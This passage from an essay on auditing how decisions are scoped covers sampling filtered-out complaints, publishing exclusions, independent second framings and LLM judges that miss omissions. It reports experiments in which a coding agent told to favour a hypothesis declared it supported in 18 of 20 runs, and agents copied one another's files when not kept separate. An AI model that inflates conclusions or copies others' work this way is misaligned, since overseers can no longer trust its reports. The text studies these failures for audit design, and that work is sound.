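Rereading a dismissed file takes 30 minutes, because it includes the company's reply and the official's notes. A discarded complaint takes 15 minutes. The auditor can therefore check 200 dismissed files or 400 discards. With a triage recall of 75%, the official wrongly dismissed 15 of 715 complaints, and the software discarded 100 valid ones among 9,000. If the auditor recognises every error, the expected results are:

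dismissed files: 200 × 15 ÷ 715 = 4.2 errors found

discards: 400 × 100 ÷ 9,000 = 4.4 errors found

The two are almost equal, but a better or worse filter changes the answer. Here the official still recognises 95% of the valid complaints that arrive:

| Triage recall | All 100 hours on dismissed files | 50 hours on each | All 100 hours on discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
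| 50% | 2.5 | 5.7 | 8.9 |

In general, sampling discards finds more errors per hour when:

share of discards that are errors ÷ hours per discard > share of dismissed files that are errors ÷ hours per file

If checking a discard also took 30 minutes, the auditor would find only 2.2 errors among the discards at 75% recall, and rereading files would be better.

The auditor does not know which row applies until after some sampling. An even split is a reasonable start, because it avoids the worst result in every row. The first estimate will still be rough. At 75% recall, 50 hours of sampling has about a 10% chance of finding no valid complaints.

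Counting errors found per hour also undervalues checking the discards. A wrongly dismissed file may reveal only one official's lapse, but several valid complaints in the discard pile may share a cause, such as software that cannot read handwriting. Fixing that cause would help everyone else it affects.

The organisation that runs the filter normally pays for the sampling, which tends to reveal the filter's mistakes, so a court or regulator may have to require it. Sampling sometimes also burdens the people sampled, as it would families in Allegheny County.

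### Publishing what was left out

An organisation can publish a list of the options, effects and types of case it excluded, with a short reason for each, while the decision can still be changed. This takes little work if staff write the list as they make the choices.

Some evidence suggests that unexplained choices deserve the most suspicion. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents list the defensible ways to analyse the data behind ten published studies, then reanalyse each study in many of those ways. Many of the choices that most affected the results had received little or no discussion in print. When the original researchers had explained an important choice, the reanalysis often supported it.

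But a stated reason can also be wrong. In five of the ten studies, the published text gave an explicit reassurance that the study's own data did not support. According to one paper, excluding certain groups left the results similar, but the exclusion reduced the effect to about zero. These counts are rough, because the ten studies were not a random sample and another company's model reached a different overall verdict on four of them. Still, they suggest that reviewers need the data and the skill to test the reasons they are given.

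Marking omissions also makes them easier to notice. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify text removed from a document. The models did poorly, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. A list of exclusions could similarly help an AI checker, and perhaps a human one.

Publishing the excluded options and the reasons for excluding them fails when nobody thought of an option, or when the reasons become boilerplate. A complaints office could not publish 9,000 people's cases, but it could publish its sorting rules and the number of complaints each rule removed, and tell each person which rule applied to them.

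### Giving the reviewer power to add

Review forms often offer only approval or rejection. A better form would let the reviewer add an option, change the proposal or send the question back. The reviewer would also need time and money for the extra analysis. In the budget model of agenda control, the power to amend moved three of the four results to the reviewer's ideal outcome.

Formal authority to intervene may not be enough. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, expertise and a practical way to intervene among the things an overseer needs. When they applied their planning template to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. Few reviewers will send a question back if doing so delays a project by a month and counts against their targets.

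The reviewer also has to think of something to add, and an incomplete list makes this harder. In one experiment, car mechanics estimated how often each of several faults would stop a car from starting. When the experimenters removed three major faults from the list, the mechanics raised their estimate for "other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject made this mistake less but still did not fully adjust.

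Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested several ways to help people list what they wanted from a decision. People listed more objectives, of similar quality, when the experimenters either gave them category names or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to add more. A review form could therefore include a few broad headings and a warning that the list above them is probably incomplete.

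An organisation might ask a language model what is missing instead. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They changed accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact, then had a model judge each note against the consultation's transcript. Across eight ways of asking, the model scored a note with an added or altered fact below the accurate version in 79 to 94% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For a missing fact, the figure was 50 to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model saw only one note, none of the eight ways reliably separated incomplete notes from complete ones.

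The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 25% of the incomplete notes and 3% of the complete ones, and another flagged 37% and 6%. Doctors may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study of a different task in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors.

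Listing the items first requires a source to list them from. The transcript of a consultation or the letters sent to a public consultation can serve as that source, but the Army Corps had no document that set out every way to supply Marion with water.

### A second framing, made before seeing the first

An organisation gets an independent second framing by giving the original request, but not the first team's brief, to another person, team or AI system. The second framer writes down the question, the options and the evidence needed. Someone then compares the two framings, and the official in charge must respond to each difference in writing.

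The order matters because people adjust towards what they have seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then with an AI's advice. On average, their final answer was about halfway between their own estimate and the AI's, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure.

AI agents also copy one another. In a separate experiment, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses about stock-market trading. When the agents later saw the five top-rated reports, many changed their methods without a good reason. 87% of those that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In early trials, where the agents were not strictly separated, they found and copied one another's files.

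Two models from the same family can frame a question differently, but the differences are limited. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all used Anthropic's Claude, 100 running Sonnet and 50 running Opus. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one type of statistic and every Opus agent chose another. Yet all 150 estimated a trend in the same way. None used relative changes, the approach 58% of human teams had taken in an earlier study of similar questions. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged the trend method.

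*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that rerunning one model with identical settings also produces varied answers. But variety is a poor test of independence, because many different answers can all leave out the same option.

A model from another company helps more, though not as much as the number of companies might suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the same pairs of sentences, and calculated how many independent judges they were worth:

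effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they came from the same developer or if they were more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives a small example where four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. These tests used questions with fixed answers, so they measure shared mistakes and are only indirect evidence about shared framing.

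A person and a model may make a better pair than two models. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on a question about immigration and support for social policy that 73 human teams had already studied. Codex's methods were as varied as people's, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. But the two agents' choices were more like each other's than like the human teams', and both agents tended to study a narrower set of countries.

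A second framing can change the conclusion. For one of the ten studies that Gao and Xiao reassessed, Claude corrected for earlier trends in every version of the analysis, while an OpenAI model working separately never proposed that correction. The published conclusion held in 10% of Claude's versions and 46% of the other model's. The person in charge can see from this comparison which choice to examine, though not which model was right.

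The sponsor usually pays, but with AI the cost can be low. Gao and Xiao spent between $28 and $96 per study on a full reassessment. But whoever writes the instructions can steer the result. In nearly 5,000 AI analyses reported in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents told to look for support backed the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The first team should therefore not write the second framer's instructions. All these experiments involved research data, and the definition of a valid complaint or a good job candidate may be harder to reframe.

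### A say in the scope, and approval of the question

People affected by a decision may know of options that neither framer has considered. An agency can publish a draft scope in plain language, ask what is missing, and reply before the study begins. The agency pays for the consultation, but participants give their time, and many poorer people will need compensation to take part. The best evidence comes from US environmental reviews, in which agencies often credited public comments when they changed a project's alternatives.

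Consultation works poorly when the people affected do not yet know they will be affected, as with next year's job applicants. Organised groups may also dominate it, and software that sorts the replies may lose the unusual ones.

Approving the question first takes less effort. Before anyone builds a model or starts an agent, a named person outside the team signs a page that states the goal, the measure that will represent it, the main exclusions and the result that would count as success. If the team later changes the measure, it needs approval again. At the car-loan company, the switch from dealers' decisions to a credit score of 500 would have needed a signature, and someone might have asked what would happen to people who scored 480.

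Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment shows why the rule for reaching a conclusion belongs on that page. When they told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 in 20 to 18. For Codex the number rose only from 3 to 5. In 12 of the 20 Claude Code runs given this instruction, the plan contained no rule for reaching a conclusion. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule also declared support, so a rule that the agent writes for itself is weak protection. The experiment did not test the safeguard proposed here, a rule set by someone else.

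Advance approval can easily become a formality. The approver may share the team's assumptions, or sign before anyone knows enough to choose a sensible measure. A short trial on real cases before approval would help with the second problem. DOGE's staff, for instance, would have seen that their question flagged a museum's heating system, although they might not have cared.

### Does the checking ever end?

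Every audit is also framed, because someone decides what the sample will test, whom to consult and who will write the second framing. Checking those choices takes another audit, which has its own blind spots. Gao and Xiao concede a version of this about their method, in which an analysis that no agent proposed "casts no vote". On this view, extra layers of audit only move the hidden choice to where fewer people will look for it.

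Another layer can be worthwhile if it misses different things, even though the objection is right that no audit can prove that nothing is missing. Suppose each framer misses half the important options. Two independent framers would together miss a quarter, and three would miss an eighth. But if a fifth of the options would never occur to any of them, and each still misses half overall, two framers would miss 31% and three would miss 24%. No number of similar framers could get below 20%. An organisation in that position should look for someone with different experience instead of adding more similar framers.

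An agency can also use evidence that does not depend on anyone's list, such as an interval cancer or a rejected applicant's success in the same job elsewhere. This evidence can reveal a mistake that every auditor shared. It is less useful when the question itself is wrong, because people must still decide which outcomes matter. The agency can at least say who made that decision and let others ask to reopen it. Someone must also decide beforehand who may ask, so this reply makes the regress manageable but does not end it.

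### If people scope badly too

People are poor at listing even their own objectives. Bond and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people wrote down their objectives for an important decision, such as choosing a business school, and then ticked the relevant items on a full list. They had left out about half of the items they later ticked. According to *Generating Objectives*, the missed objectives seemed almost as important to them as those they had written down. Siebert and Keeney (2015) found in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* that people also identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set was not obvious.

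AI agents can list far more analytical options. One of Gao and Xiao's agents proposed between 138 and 266 for each of the ten studies. Alizadeh and colleagues found that 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, a useful check that none of the human plans mentioned. An organisation that insisted on human framing could therefore easily end up with a narrower scope.

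This is a strong argument against leaving the framing to people alone, but a weaker one for leaving it to AI, since people and agents left out different things in both experiments. Having them work together seems sensible, but neither experiment tested this, and the person might defer to the longer list. Having the person write their version first would reduce that risk.

### If wider scope means delay and longer lists

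Every new right to add something gives opponents a way to delay a project, as in Marion, and gives nervous officials a reason to fall back on standard lists of topics, as in Britain. A duty to give reasons for every exclusion could produce more defensive paperwork, and reviewers who spend time on excluded items have less time for the people whose cases are already before them.

Some of the designs avoid most of this burden. An agency can keep a study narrow if it publishes what it excluded. A second AI framing can take a few hours. An approver can reject a bad question before anyone spends money answering it, which might have saved Marion several years.

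Consultation and the power to amend cause delay, and a determined opponent will use them to stall. Deadlines help, and so does limiting the number of rounds, as the judge did for search terms in the chicken antitrust case. But a strict limit will sometimes exclude a good late objection, such as the correction about Rend Lake.

An organisation can also save the slower safeguards for choices that are hard to reverse. If a filter delays a refund by a week and people can ask for a second look, occasionally checking a sample of the requests it filtered out is probably enough. A county should spend more time deciding which reports of neglect to leave uninvestigated, because a child may be hurt before anyone discovers a mistake.
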